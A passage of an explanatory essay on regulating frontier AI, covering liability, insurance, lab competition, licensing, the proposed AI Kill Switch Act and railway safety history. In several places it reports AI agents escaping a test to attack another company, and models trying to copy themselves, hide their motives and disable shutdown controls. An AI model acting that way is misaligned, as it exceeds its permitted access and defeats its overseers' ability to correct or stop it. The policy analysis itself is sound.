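That leaves the firm's ability to pay. Suppose a developer is worth $2 billion, and its model has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion in harm. The expected harm is $100 million a year. A safeguard that halves the chance would reduce the expected harm to society by $50 million a year, so it is worth buying if it costs $10 million a year.

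The developer, however, can lose only the $2 billion it has, so its expected loss is $2 million a year, which the safeguard would reduce to $1 million. A developer that considers only its profits will not pay $10 million for a safeguard that saves it $1 million, even if the courts work perfectly and it knows the risk exactly. Economists call a firm judgment-proof when it has too little money to pay for the harm it could cause.

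| What the developer is worth | Its own saving per year from the safeguard | Society's saving per year |
|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | $1 million | $50 million |
| $20 billion | $10 million | $50 million |
| $100 billion or more | $50 million | $50 million |

The safeguard would pay for itself only if the developer were worth more than $20 billion. However, safety is slightly cheaper for a firm that might go bankrupt, because the firm can't lose money in a lawsuit that it has already spent on safety. At odds of 1 in 1,000, this reduces the real price of a dollar of care by only a tenth of a cent.

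One reply from defenders of the market is that a firm has more to lose than its assets, because a disaster would ruin its reputation. This is true where customers can choose a safer rival, but Trout cites research suggesting that concern for reputation deters carelessness less as competition increases. Firms in the same industry also partly share a reputation. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 damaged the whole American nuclear industry, and a comparable AI accident might do the same to every lab. If five labs would suffer equally, the one that caused the accident would bear only a fifth of the industry's loss.

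Another reply is insurance. If insurers charge careless firms higher premiums, those firms pay now for the risk of a future disaster. But a judgment-proof firm won't buy much cover voluntarily, because it would be paying to insure losses that bankruptcy already spares it. The law would have to require insurance, as Trout (2024) recommended in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, using nuclear power as the model.

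Trout estimates that insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company. If the developer in the example had to carry that much insurance on top of its own $2 billion in assets, a fair premium would be $20 million a year without the safeguard and $10 million with it. The safeguard would also reduce the expected losses to the developer's own assets by $1 million, for a total saving of $11 million. The developer would therefore buy the safeguard if it cost $10 million. It would refuse if the safeguard cost $15 million, even though buying it would leave society $35 million better off.

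This also assumes that the insurer can estimate the risk and check that the safeguard is in place. If the insurer does neither, insurance can make firms less careful, because someone else pays for their mistakes. Trout finds that exclusions and limits in ordinary policies currently leave catastrophic AI risk largely uninsured. He works for a company that insures AI, so he has an interest in compulsory insurance, though he wrote the 2025 paper without the company's funding.

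The strongest reply is that the best-known labs are no longer small. In 2025 Trout judged that giants such as Google and Microsoft could survive a $20 billion claim and that many startups could not. He was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic, which are both worth far more now. On paper they belong in the bottom row of the table, where the firm's interest matches society's. But their market value might not be available to pay victims, because customers and investors might flee after a catastrophe and the shares could be worth little by the time the claims arrived. No company could pay for harm in the trillions.

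Small developers are harder to regulate than large ones because they have little to lose, and so have the least reason to be careful. A small firm may not be able to train a frontier model, but it can download an open-weight one and remove its safeguards. The economist Judson Boomhower studied a similar problem among oil and gas producers in Texas after the state required them to insure against environmental damage. Pollution fell, and the smallest producers went out of business. A rule that makes small firms more careful also burdens them the most.

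Shavell concluded that society is broadly right to leave most ordinary accidents to the courts and have regulators directly control serious hazards to health and the environment. In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, Shavell (1984) adds that using liability and regulation together is generally better than using either alone. A regulator who knows too little to set the perfect standard can set a modest minimum, and the threat of lawsuits gives firms that can pay damages a reason to exceed it.

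Applied to AI, this theory favours liability for bad advice and lost payments, and some regulation for catastrophes. It does not by itself favour licensing, because a binding standard that required the $10 million safeguard would also solve the problem in the example if inspectors caught violators in time. Licensing has an advantage over such a standard only when an inspection after release would come too late.

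### Wildavsky's case for trial and error

All these calculations depend on somebody knowing which safeguard works. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought people usually don't know, and in *Searching for Safety* (1988) he argued that societies become safer mainly by trying things, making mistakes and correcting them. He called this strategy resilience, and contrasted it with anticipation, in which a central authority predicts dangers and prevents them.

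*Searching for (AI) Safety* (2024), an article from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, applies three of his principles to AI, including that some uncertainty always remains and that safety and danger come from the same things, so removing a risk also removes some protection. Anthropic's Claude Mythos model illustrates the second of these. In April 2026 the company revealed that the model had learned to find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. That ability can help defenders repair software and attackers break into it, so a rule that delays such a model delays both uses.

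Wildavsky called his third principle the rule of sacrifice. He held that a system stays stable because its parts take risks, and that "if the parts of a system are prevented from facing risks", the whole cannot adapt to new dangers. When one bank's payment agent fails, for example, other banks learn from it. Wildavsky also thought that economic growth protects people, since richer societies can afford better hospitals and sturdier houses. On this view, a precaution that makes a society poorer may cause deaths that nobody counts.

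Wildavsky still thought anticipation was the better strategy when people can predict a danger well and know what to do about it. If either condition is missing, he recommended relying more on resilience, and if both are missing, relying on it almost entirely. By this test, a bank should block payments to unlisted accounts in advance, because the fraud is predictable and the remedy is known. Loss of control over a very capable AI would probably fail both conditions, so by this test, trial and error would be the better strategy for the danger that most worries supporters of licensing.

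Relying on trial and error is hard to accept if the harm is irreversible. People must survive the error, and the damage must be limited enough for them to learn from it. A released pathogen may allow neither. Wildavsky's two conditions concern knowledge, not severity, but his rule of sacrifice is relevant to severity. He accepted risks to the parts for the sake of the whole, which does not justify accepting a danger that threatens the whole at once.

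AEI concludes from the rule of sacrifice that open-source AI should be a cornerstone of safety. Thousands of independent users may well find more flaws than one lab would. But publishing a model's parameters is irreversible, so if users find a catastrophic flaw, the developer can't recall the copies.

Irreversibility is a reason to keep trials small, but it does not prove that a regulator would choose well. A poorly informed regulator could block the model that would have helped most with defence. A lab can keep trials small by testing a model in a sealed environment, then releasing it to a few hundred users, and then to everyone. This keeps most of the learning that Wildavsky valued and limits the harm from each error. Whether a lab will go through those stages voluntarily depends on what it loses by waiting.

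### The race between labs

Trout came to think that competition distorts the labs' choices more than their inability to pay for a major accident does. He doubts that Altman or Musk would act very differently if the law required OpenAI and xAI to hold $20 billion in cash in case of such an accident.

Many people inside the labs agree that competition is the problem. On 28 July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories, who later numbered more than 1,300, included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), a post by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces the text. The signatories warn that automated AI research could accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down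 alone. They ask the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown, but they do not ask for the slowdown itself.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' situation to the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two equal labs must decide whether to delay a model for more testing. If both delay, customers wait and each lab loses $1 billion. If only one delays, $5 billion in sales moves to the other. Each lab that rushes also risks an accident, which costs both labs $1 billion each in expectation because the public blames the whole industry.

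| | Lab B delays | Lab B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A delays** | Each loses $1 billion | A loses $6 billion, B gains $4 billion |
| **Lab A rushes** | A gains $4 billion, B loses $6 billion | Each loses $2 billion |

A does better by rushing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore rush and lose $2 billion each, although each would have preferred that both delay. Harm to the public, which the table leaves out, makes the outcome worse.

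Huang is right that nobody forces a lab to launch an unsafe product, but in the example, delaying would leave Lab A $4 billion or $5 billion worse off than rushing. Dina reports that he also told Klein he had not come across chief executives before who wanted exemptions from antitrust and product liability law in order to slow down. His better point is that unsafe releases invite lawsuits. If rushing cost a lab more than $6 billion in expected damages and lost reputation, instead of $1 billion, it would delay whatever its rival did. The disagreement is therefore about whether a lab pays for the harm it risks. It probably does when the harm falls on its customers, but it doesn't when the harm falls on strangers who can't trace it or when the harm exceeds what the lab is worth.

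The labs' behaviour in 2026 gives each side some support. Altman said that the Hugging Face breach forced OpenAI to pause training. Fortune (2026) reported in September that both OpenAI and Anthropic had taken steps to pause training while they investigated incidents in cybersecurity tests. A lab can therefore stop without an agreement, but both companies were reportedly also working on new, more powerful models at the time. A short pause after an embarrassing incident sets a lab back much less than a long one that rivals can use to get ahead.

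The letter is evidence of what its signatories believe about their employers. They are well placed to know, and many are senior, but they are a small minority. Mowshowitz quotes one count, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, of about 10 per cent of Anthropic's employees, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's. The letter also does not measure how much business a lab would lose by slowing down.

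If the signatories are right, the remedy is a rule that binds all competitors at once, because each lab could then delay without losing customers to another. Licensing, a compulsory standard or the agreement Amodei wants would each do this. Any American law would leave Chinese labs free to continue, which is why the letter asks for an international effort.

### How large the risk is

The $10 million safeguard was well worth its cost because the chance of disaster was 1 in 1,000 a year. At 1 in a million, it would save society only $50,000 a year, and requiring it would be a waste. At 1 in 10, it would save $5 billion a year. It breaks even at 1 in 5,000. Economists can show how the answer depends on the chance of disaster, but they can't tell us what that chance is.

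No one else has a reliable figure either. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology behind current AI, has put the chance that AI causes human extinction within three decades at 10 to 20 per cent. Spread evenly over thirty years, the lower figure is about 1 in 285 a year. Huang told Klein that Hinton's estimate was irresponsible and not grounded in science. The economist Tyler Cowen, whom AEI quotes, regards extinction as one of many distant possibilities that deserve no special weight. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute says some experts put the chance of AI destroying civilisation at 2 to 20 per cent, while others put it above 90 per cent. He says a bridge would be closed immediately if its engineers disagreed in this way.

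None of these figures comes from a record of failures like the one behind an aircraft's safety target, so Huang has good reason to distrust Hinton's precision. But the case against the safeguard depends on the yearly chance being below 1 in 5,000, and no record of failures supports that either.

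## The arguments over licensing frontier AI models

Someone who thinks the yearly chance of an AI disaster is well above 1 in 5,000 still has to choose a rule that would reduce it. Licensing is the obvious candidate if inspecting a model after its release would be too late. Some opponents say no government could enforce licensing. Others fear that licensing, if enforced, would protect a few companies from competition and make security worse.

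### What a licence would require

In May 2023, Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license AI development above a certain level of capability. The agency would be able to take the licence away from a company that broke its safety standards. Later that year Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework for a similar law.

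Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, a group of lawyers and computer scientists mostly at Stanford, describe these proposals and several others in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024). They distinguish licensing from registration, which is closer to filling in a form so that the government knows who is doing what.

The proposals differ over what should trigger the licence requirement. Altman proposed basing it on a model's capability, and OpenAI and others also suggested a threshold of computing power used in training. Blumenthal and Hawley would cover sophisticated general-purpose models and AI that companies use in high-risk situations. A bill from Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham required a licence only from platforms with many users and large sales. Guha and colleagues point out that OpenAI was fairly obscure before it released ChatGPT, so a rule based on company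 size can miss the company that matters.

To get a licence under the Blumenthal-Hawley framework, a company would have to give an independent oversight body information about its model. It would also have to run programmes for managing risk, governing data, testing models before release and reporting incidents. The oversight body could audit the company.

"Frontier AI Regulation" (2023), a paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI, discusses two kinds of licence. A developer would need the first to deploy a high-risk model widely, and would get it by showing that the model met safety standards. The second would cover development, because a dangerous model might leak, be stolen or do harm in a small trial, and some companies may never plan a wide release. To get it, a developer would need good security, a register of incidents and a risk assessment before each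 large training run. A licence that covered only deployment would not have applied to the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

An authority that can grant a licence must also be able to revoke it. This is simple for a model that runs on the developer's own computers, because the developer can switch it off. If the model is open-weight, revocation could stop further distribution but could not recall copies people have already downloaded.

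None of these proposals has become law. Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, reports that an executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary scheme for labs to share models with federal evaluators, with a provision that the order must not be read as authorising compulsory licensing. President Trump had withdrawn a more ambitious draft, although some of his senior economic advisers had argued that labs should release frontier models only after demonstrating their safety.

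The proposal before Congress closest to a licence goes much further than Altman did. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal regulator had clear rules and a process for reviewing models, according to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Most other bills would require less. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act, for example, covers disclosure, outside audits and incident reports.

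The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, recalls that Trump had promised to become "Mr. Veto" if they did. A licensing law would need his signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

### Whether anyone could enforce it

A government can punish unlicensed training only if it notices the training. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, consider a rule requiring data centres to report customers who use more than a set amount of computing power. They argue that it would catch less each year because any given level of ability keeps getting cheaper to reach. Between 2012 and 2019, the cost of training an image classifier to the same standard fell by a factor of 44. At that rate, a model that cost $100 million to train would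 cost about $2.3 million seven years later.

Their other example was Falcon, one of the best open language models of 2023, which took 384 chips and 60 days to train. At the hourly prices they quote, that costs between $0.8 million and $2.3 million, and bulk buyers pay less. Thousands of organisations could afford it. A government would need what Narayanan and Kapoor call "increasingly draconian surveillance measures" and unprecedented international cooperation to police them all. They conclude that licensing would achieve a delay of a few years at most.

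A supporter of licensing can accept nearly all of this. If only rich companies can build a given model for a few years, other people can use that time to find out what it does and prepare for it. The leading companies also spend more as costs fall, so a few companies still build the most capable models each year. A licensing threshold that rose with the frontier would continue to cover them. The dangerous abilities of one year would still become cheap to reproduce a few years later, so the delay helps only if the country uses it to prepare.

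Koonin, a former under secretary for science at the US Department of Energy, thinks inspectors would have nothing to look at because AI training, unlike a nuclear or biological weapons programme, leaves no traces that outsiders can detect. A nuclear weapons programme needs uranium or plutonium and large plants that satellites can see. A biological weapons programme is easier to hide, but a company that makes DNA to order can recognise a dangerous sequence, and a government that vaccinates its own people against a rare disease may expose its programme. A data centre, however, looks much the same from outside whether it is forecasting the weather or training a model, and anyone can copy the finished model in seconds.

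He adds that countries keep agreements when they give up little by doing so, and that they would give up a lot under this one because of AI's military value. In his view, democracies would comply while authoritarian governments would cheat. A rule that slowed only Western labs would let their rivals take the lead.

This is a good argument against expecting an American licence to control AI worldwide, but it is weaker against licensing American labs. Koonin's example of training that nobody could distinguish from ordinary computing is a model of 70 billion parameters on a rented cluster, which is small by 2026 frontier standards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make no secret of training frontier models. Koonin himself would legally require frontier labs in the United States to keep records of their models' abilities, test results and incidents for a government body to see. He also sees merit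 in supervision like that of banks, including the power to demand fixes. An inspector who can enter a lab and read those records could also check whether it has a licence.

Koonin replies that banks submit to supervision because they need charters, deposit insurance and access to the central bank, while a lab that disliked its supervisor could move abroad or publish its model. But a lab that moved would still want American customers, and Congress could require a licence to sell to them. Publication is the more serious problem because it can't be undone.

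### Fewer builders and shared weaknesses

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that licensing would make AI more dangerous by leaving fewer companies to build it. If thousands of applications run on one model, an attacker who finds a flaw in the model can exploit all of them. Such a common-cause failure could affect a whole economy, and it need not involve an attacker. If every employer screens applicants with the same model, a person it wrongly rejects for one job will be rejected for all of them. The few companies left would also have great influence over what people read and over the politicians who regulate them.

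Guha and colleagues agree that established firms can bear the cost of a licence more easily. They add that outsiders can find flaws in open models, and that licensing might make this harder.

But by Narayanan and Kapoor's own account, thousands of applications already depended on GPT-3.5 in 2023, when nobody needed a licence. The cost of training had already concentrated the industry. How much licensing would add to this depends on the threshold. If it applies only to models that cost at least $100 million to train, a $2 million licence application would add at most 2 per cent to the cost and probably deter few of the companies that could pay for the training. A ban on releasing such models openly would matter much more, because many smaller firms build on open models that they could not afford to train.

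### Mowshowitz's rejoinder

Zvi Mowshowitz says that people who call licensing unenforceable also tend to say it would stifle competition. He thinks it is very hard for both to be true, because a rule nobody can enforce should not stifle anyone. He also complains that warnings about concentration and shared security flaws don't address the risk of extinction, which is why many people want licences.

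He allows for one important exception, a rule that hampers some developers but not enough of them. Suppose ten organisations could train a dangerous model. Nine obey the law and wait six months for approval, and the tenth trains in secret. The rule has delayed nine projects and failed to stop the tenth, so both complaints are correct. Laws often work like this. One of Mowshowitz's readers cited American limits on opiates, which probably reduced total use but drove many people to illegal suppliers.

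The value of such a rule depends on who creates the danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the ten has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a disaster, and that the approval process halves this chance for the nine that obey. The expected number of disasters falls from 10 in 1,000 to 5.5 in 1,000, a cut of 45 per cent. If the tenth is instead a criminal group with a 50-in-1,000 chance, the total falls only from 59 in 1,000 to 54.5 in 1,000, or about 8 per cent, for the same cost and delay.

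An accident inside a leading lab resembles the first case, because the builders are well known and mostly obey the law, so a licence would bind the people most likely to cause the harm. A criminal altering an open-weight model resembles the second. Narayanan and Kapoor write mainly about misuse, and Mowshowitz mainly about AI that escapes control, which explains a good deal of their disagreement. Mowshowitz is right that the two objections weaken each other if they concern the same developers, but they don't conflict if one concerns developers who obey the law and the other concerns everyone else.

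### Tests worth requiring

A licensing authority also has to decide which models pass. Guha and colleagues explain that pre-sale tests work best when they imitate how the product is used, as a crash test imitates a common collision. A general-purpose model has no single use for a test to imitate.

Guha and colleagues use biological weapons to illustrate the problem. In a 2023 exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, students without scientific training questioned chatbots for an hour. The chatbots suggested four pathogens that could cause a pandemic and explained how to make them from synthetic DNA. Guha and colleagues later found much the same pointers on Wikipedia. An authority that refused a licence because of those answers would have blocked a model for giving information that was already easy to find. They suggest that controls on laboratories and materials might do more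 good. The comparison shows that a test has to measure how much a model adds to the help people can already get. Models have become far more capable since then, so the comparison doesn't establish how much a current model would help an attacker.

Updates also complicate licensing, because developers change their models often and a change can introduce new dangers. Requiring approval for every change will delay fixes, but without any such requirement, a company may soon be selling a model that the licensing authority never examined.

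The United States already licenses some AI. By August 2024 the Food and Drug Administration had approved 950 medical devices that use it, the first of them in 1995. The agency has begun to let makers describe future updates in advance, so that one approval covers them. Each of these devices does a narrow medical job, however, and Guha and colleagues doubt that the same process and timetable would suit frontier models. They suggest that a government try out new products under supervision in a "regulatory sandbox" before it writes a licensing law. (This sandbox is a legal arrangement rather than a sealed computing environment.)

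Labs already decide whether a model is safe enough to release. Anthropic promised in 2023 not to deploy models that showed a potential for catastrophic misuse, and Guha and colleagues think such a policy could easily become a licence with compulsory audits. If the tests are good enough for a lab to base its decision on, a regulator can require them of every lab. If they aren't, the lab has no better basis for deciding than a regulator would. Huang wants labs to rely on verification, so the lack of good tests is a problem for him too.

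A lab that discovers a bad test can replace it the same week, while a bad test in a regulation binds every company until officials revise the rule. That favours the British approach of setting a goal and letting the developer make the case for how to meet it. But this approach depends on expert regulators, and Guha and colleagues doubt that the American government could hire and keep enough of them.

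### Free speech and administrative law

In the United States, a company that lost its licence could go to court. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines whether an approval rule would survive a legal challenge. Mark and Scher both work for organisations concerned with dangerous AI, and they call approval rules a sound policy.

The First Amendment to the American constitution protects freedom of speech, and courts are especially suspicious of a "prior restraint", which blocks speech before it is published. The closest precedent for AI licensing is a case from the 1990s, in which Daniel Bernstein challenged a law that required a licence to export Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. He argued that the law stopped him from teaching or publishing his own work. A federal district court agreed that his software was speech. The appeals court did not extend this to object code,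 the version of a program that only a machine reads. The Supreme Court never heard the case, so the law is still unsettled.

Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms engineers write to train a model, because people read and discuss them. It probably does not protect the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, because these instruct a machine. A critic could answer that the weights can't be separated from the text they generate, and Mark and Scher accept that a user's text is probably protected speech. They still expect courts to permit a rule that requires companies to get approval before releasing models, if it includes proper procedures for challenging a decision. They are less hopeful about classifying AI research as secret, which the government could defend only by proving a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public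 safety.

They think administrative law is the bigger obstacle to licensing. American courts no longer let an agency claim a major new power from an old, vague statute, so Congress would have to pass a new one. The agency would then have to follow the usual rulemaking procedures, which may be too slow for AI. The constitutional objection is thus a reason to draft a licensing law carefully and have it regulate the release of models rather than the publication of ideas, but it doesn't rule out such a law.

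### Kapoor and Narayanan's alternative

In 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI is dangerous enough to justify extraordinary rules about what companies may sell. They describe three marks of an extraordinary intervention:

- It is precautionary, meaning that it restricts people because of harm that has not yet happened.
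- It restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as the maker of a tool that a criminal might misuse.
- It bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration.

An intervention with more of these marks needs a stronger justification. A licence that Congress enacted after debate would have the first mark but not the third, and whether it had the second would depend on the danger. A lab is directly responsible when its own agents break out of a test and attack another company, but not when a criminal misuses its model. By this standard, a licence meant to prevent accidents is easier to justify than one meant to prevent misuse.

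Kapoor and Narayanan now think restriction gains even less time than they thought in 2023. Open-weight models and paid access to the labs' systems have put the public at most a few months behind the frontier. A government would have to restrict both to preserve a longer gap, and they fear it would keep extending its powers over what people may build and publish. They ask supporters of restriction where they would stop. They also warn that one breakthrough that makes training cheap could defeat a policy that depends on a single barrier.

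They see some value in a delay of a few months. They accept that testing before release could give defenders time to prepare, and they describe export controls on chips as a modest measure. They mainly object that governments put their effort into the delay and neglect the preparation.

Kapoor and Narayanan use "preparation" to mean societal resilience. When worms began to spread across the early internet, companies improved their browsers and operating systems, repaired software faster, and paid people who reported flaws, but nobody restricted access to computers. Researchers also published automatic tools that found flaws on a scale no human could match, and defenders came to rely on them. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the change was painful, and that for a while 15-year-olds could bring down large shopping sites.

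For AI, they want experts to attack and repair the systems of schools, hospitals, power grids, small businesses and government offices, most of which cannot afford this work. They would also pay people to find flaws in products beyond those of technology companies. To guard against biological attacks, they would screen orders for synthetic DNA, track dangerous materials and ask trusted experts to look for gaps in defenses. These measures would help whether or not an attacker used AI.

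Kapoor and Narayanan say their approach requires Congress to pass laws and provide money, and agencies to cooperate, build early-warning systems and pass information to the people who need it. They call the government's record "underwhelming". Even on measures that both sides support, such as transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers, they had seen no concrete federal action. They blame an American system in which too many people can block a decision. A restriction on AI companies is easier to impose because the president can act alone and the companies bear most of the cost.

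This admission weakens the case for resilience as a substitute for licensing. Kapoor and Narayanan compare a licensing system, which governments would probably run badly, with public works that they have mostly failed to start. They say resilience would be far less burdensome than strict control of AI, but give no figures for either. Resilience also moves the cost from the labs to taxpayers and hospitals, so the labs have no more reason to be careful than before.

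Mark and Scher also doubt that society could recover if an AI system surpassed human intelligence in general. Kapoor and Narayanan's argument is much more convincing for their own examples, which are cyberattacks and biological attacks by people.

### A brake that the law requires

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) combines the two approaches by requiring an engineered safeguard while leaving companies free to release what they like. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. It would require the largest developers to maintain the ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down completely. A supporter called the bill "the braking system that lets American AI accelerate" in a statement published by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

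The Act would cover an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at current American cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Because the $100 million threshold is a price, the amount of computing needed to reach it would rise as computing became cheaper. This would keep the law focused on the most advanced models, but a model could fall outside it without becoming any less dangerous. The Department of Homeland Security would have to review the definitions every year and could correct this.

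A company would have 15 days to report a "covered incident". These incidents include a model interfering with an order to shut it down, a model concealing its actions from a monitor, a loss of control, and unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of damage. If the department determined that such an incident had occurred, it could order a proportionate response, up to a complete shutdown. The company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but the request would not suspend the order. The company could also go to court.

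This is not a licence, because companies would not need permission to release a model, and the emergency power would begin only after something had gone wrong. On Kapoor and Narayanan's scale it is a fairly ordinary measure, since it responds to actual incidents, applies to the company whose model caused them and would go through Congress.

The Act might not have applied to the incident that made it famous. It excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents began their attack inside a test. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) also notes that OpenAI had not yet released one of the models involved, while the Act covers only systems that a company offers to others. A lawyer could argue that the test ended once the agents escaped, because the Act defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment,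 but that would not solve the problem of the unreleased model. The gap may be an accident of timing, since a draft with the same exclusion is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the attack.

People also disagree about whether a shutdown control would work. Semafor reports that AI models have already tried to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable a shutdown control. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates told NBC that models could not yet seize computers and resist being turned off, and that lawmakers should require monitoring instead. If he is right, a shutdown control is an easy precaution that would work today. If models learn to evade it, requiring companies to have one will not be enough, and somebody will have to test it against a model that is trying to defeat it. The Act provides for an inspection after an emergency order, but does not require such a test beforehand.

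Shutting down a model is fail-safe only if nothing important depends on the model. A hospital or bank that relied on it could be in trouble within minutes. Under the Act, the department must consider this risk, as well as slower steps such as limiting use or moving customers to an earlier version. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, complain that proposals for kill switches leave it unclear who would use them, on what and when. This Act names the official and lists the incidents, but lets that official decide how extensive the shutdown should be.

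The fine for defying an emergency order could reach $20 million a day, about 15 times the daily revenue of a company that just met the $500 million threshold. A company that earned $20 billion a year from its model would take in about $55 million a day, so it could pay the fine and still profit from disobeying. The government would then have to ask a court to stop it.

At the end of November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected caucus chair, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in January, after which its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Giella reports that in September the Senate blocked a similar bill by John Kennedy, a Republican, that would have required developers to install an emergency shutdown control.

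## Brakes and seat belts: the record of railways and cars

Huang cites the modern passenger car as proof that technology brings safety, and supporters of the AI Kill Switch Act compare their bill to a brake. Railways and cars have records long enough to test these comparisons. Historians know roughly when engineers invented each safety device, when governments required it and how many people died before and after.

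### The air brake

Brakemen on American freight trains in the 1880s climbed along the roofs of moving cars and turned a brake wheel on each one by hand. To couple two cars, a worker stood between them as they came together. *The Federal Railroad Safety Program* (McDonald, 1993) reports that in 1893 accidents killed one trainman in 115 and injured one in nine.

George Westinghouse had patented a remedy in 1869. In his air brake, a pipe carried compressed air from the locomotive to every car, so the engineer could stop the whole train. The first version used air pressure to apply the brakes, so they failed if the train broke in two. Westinghouse later made the brake fail-safe by reversing the arrangement. Pressure in the pipe now held the brakes off, and when that pressure fell, air from a reservoir on each car applied them.

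Railroads had fitted air brakes to nearly all their passenger trains by about 1877, without a federal law requiring it. Freight trains took much longer. In 1889, 95 per cent of passenger cars had automatic air brakes, but fewer than 8 per cent of freight cars did (Usselman 1984, *Air Brakes for Freight Trains*).

One explanation is that passengers were customers, so a railroad that killed them lost business, while the death of a brakeman or other worker cost it very little. Aldrich's *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970* puts that cost at perhaps $200, because courts usually accepted that the worker had known the risk or was partly to blame. This fits the economic theory that markets protect customers better than other people.

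But the railroads also had practical reasons to wait. They constantly exchanged freight cars, and one car without an air pipe cut off the brakes on every car behind it. A company that fitted its own cars therefore gained little until the others did the same. The brake also worked badly on long freight trains. In trials in 1886, the front cars braked much earlier than the rear ones, which caused violent shocks. Westinghouse solved this in 1887 with a larger pipe and a new valve. If Congress had required air brakes on freight trains in 1880, railroads would have had to install a brake that did not yet work well on long trains.

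Some railroads adopted the air brake voluntarily once it worked. On the Northern Pacific, 75 to 80 per cent of freight cars had air brakes by 1891, according to a historical note published by Stanford University. Aldrich explains that air brakes and automatic couplers also made railroads more productive. Usselman found that most companies acted only after their trade association had found ways to agree on common equipment.

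In March 1893, Congress passed the Safety Appliance Act, *An act to promote the safety of employees and travelers upon railroads*, which gave railroads until 1 January 1898 to fit automatic couplers and enough air brakes for the engineer to control each train. The railroads, short of money in the depression of the 1890s, asked for more time, and the Interstate Commerce Commission gave them until August 1900. A second act in 1903 required working air brakes on half the cars in each train, and the commission raised this to 75 per cent in 1905 and 85 per cent in 1910. By then, only 1.3 per cent of the country's 2.1 million freight cars lacked air brakes, according to official figures in Chest of Books' *Use Of Air Or Train Brakes*.

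Aldrich gives death rates for trainmen in three years, one before the act and one after its final deadline. The row for other causes is the total rate minus the rates for braking and coupling.

| Deaths per 1,000 American trainmen | 1889 | 1895 | 1901 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking (falls from cars and blows from overhead obstructions) | 3.25 | 2.44 | 2.03 |
| Coupling | 1.73 | 1.20 | 0.78 |
| Other causes | 3.54 | 2.81 | 4.54 |
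| All causes | 8.52 | 6.45 | 7.35 |

Between 1889 and 1901, the death rate from braking fell by 38 per cent and the rate from coupling by 55 per cent, while the rate from other causes rose by 28 per cent. If railway work had become safer in general, all three should have fallen. The new equipment therefore probably saved many lives.

The table is weaker evidence about the law. For both braking and coupling deaths, more than half of the fall came by 1895, three years before the original deadline. Some companies were adopting the equipment anyway, and others may have been preparing for the law. The depression may also confuse the comparison. In McDonald's yearly figures, coupling deaths fell by 42 per cent, from 310 in 1893 to 181 in 1894. The number of trainmen fell by only 11 per cent, so job losses explain little of this, though those who kept their jobs may have coupled fewer cars. From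 1893 to 1908, the coupling death rate fell from 1.73 to 0.70 per 1,000 trainmen. The law's clearest contribution was to make the slower companies fit equipment that worked properly only when everyone had it.

The total death rate fell by only 14 per cent between 1889 and 1901, and American trainmen were still more than three times as likely to die at work as British ones. Congress then regulated many other parts of locomotives and freight cars. Aldrich thinks these rules did little because they dealt with minor risks. He gives more credit to liability. In 1908 Congress made it much easier for railroad workers to recover damages, and the cost of a death rose from about $200 to about $2,000. Fatality rates among railroad employees fell steadily after 1910. Large companies in many industries set up safety departments in the same years, after states made employers compensate injured workers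 automatically. Small companies improved less, partly because their insurance premiums depended little on their accident records.

### From the invention of the seat belt to its use

Ford sold its 1956 cars with a package of safety features, including stronger door latches and a steering wheel designed to cushion the driver. Lap belts were optional. Chevrolet outsold Ford that year, and many people in the industry concluded that safety does not sell. One year's sales were weak evidence for that, since people choose a car for many reasons.

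In 1959 Volvo introduced the three-point belt, which its engineer Nils Bohlin had designed to hold the chest as well as the hips. Volvo let other manufacturers use the patent for free. American manufacturers still took about fifteen years to make the belt standard in front seats.

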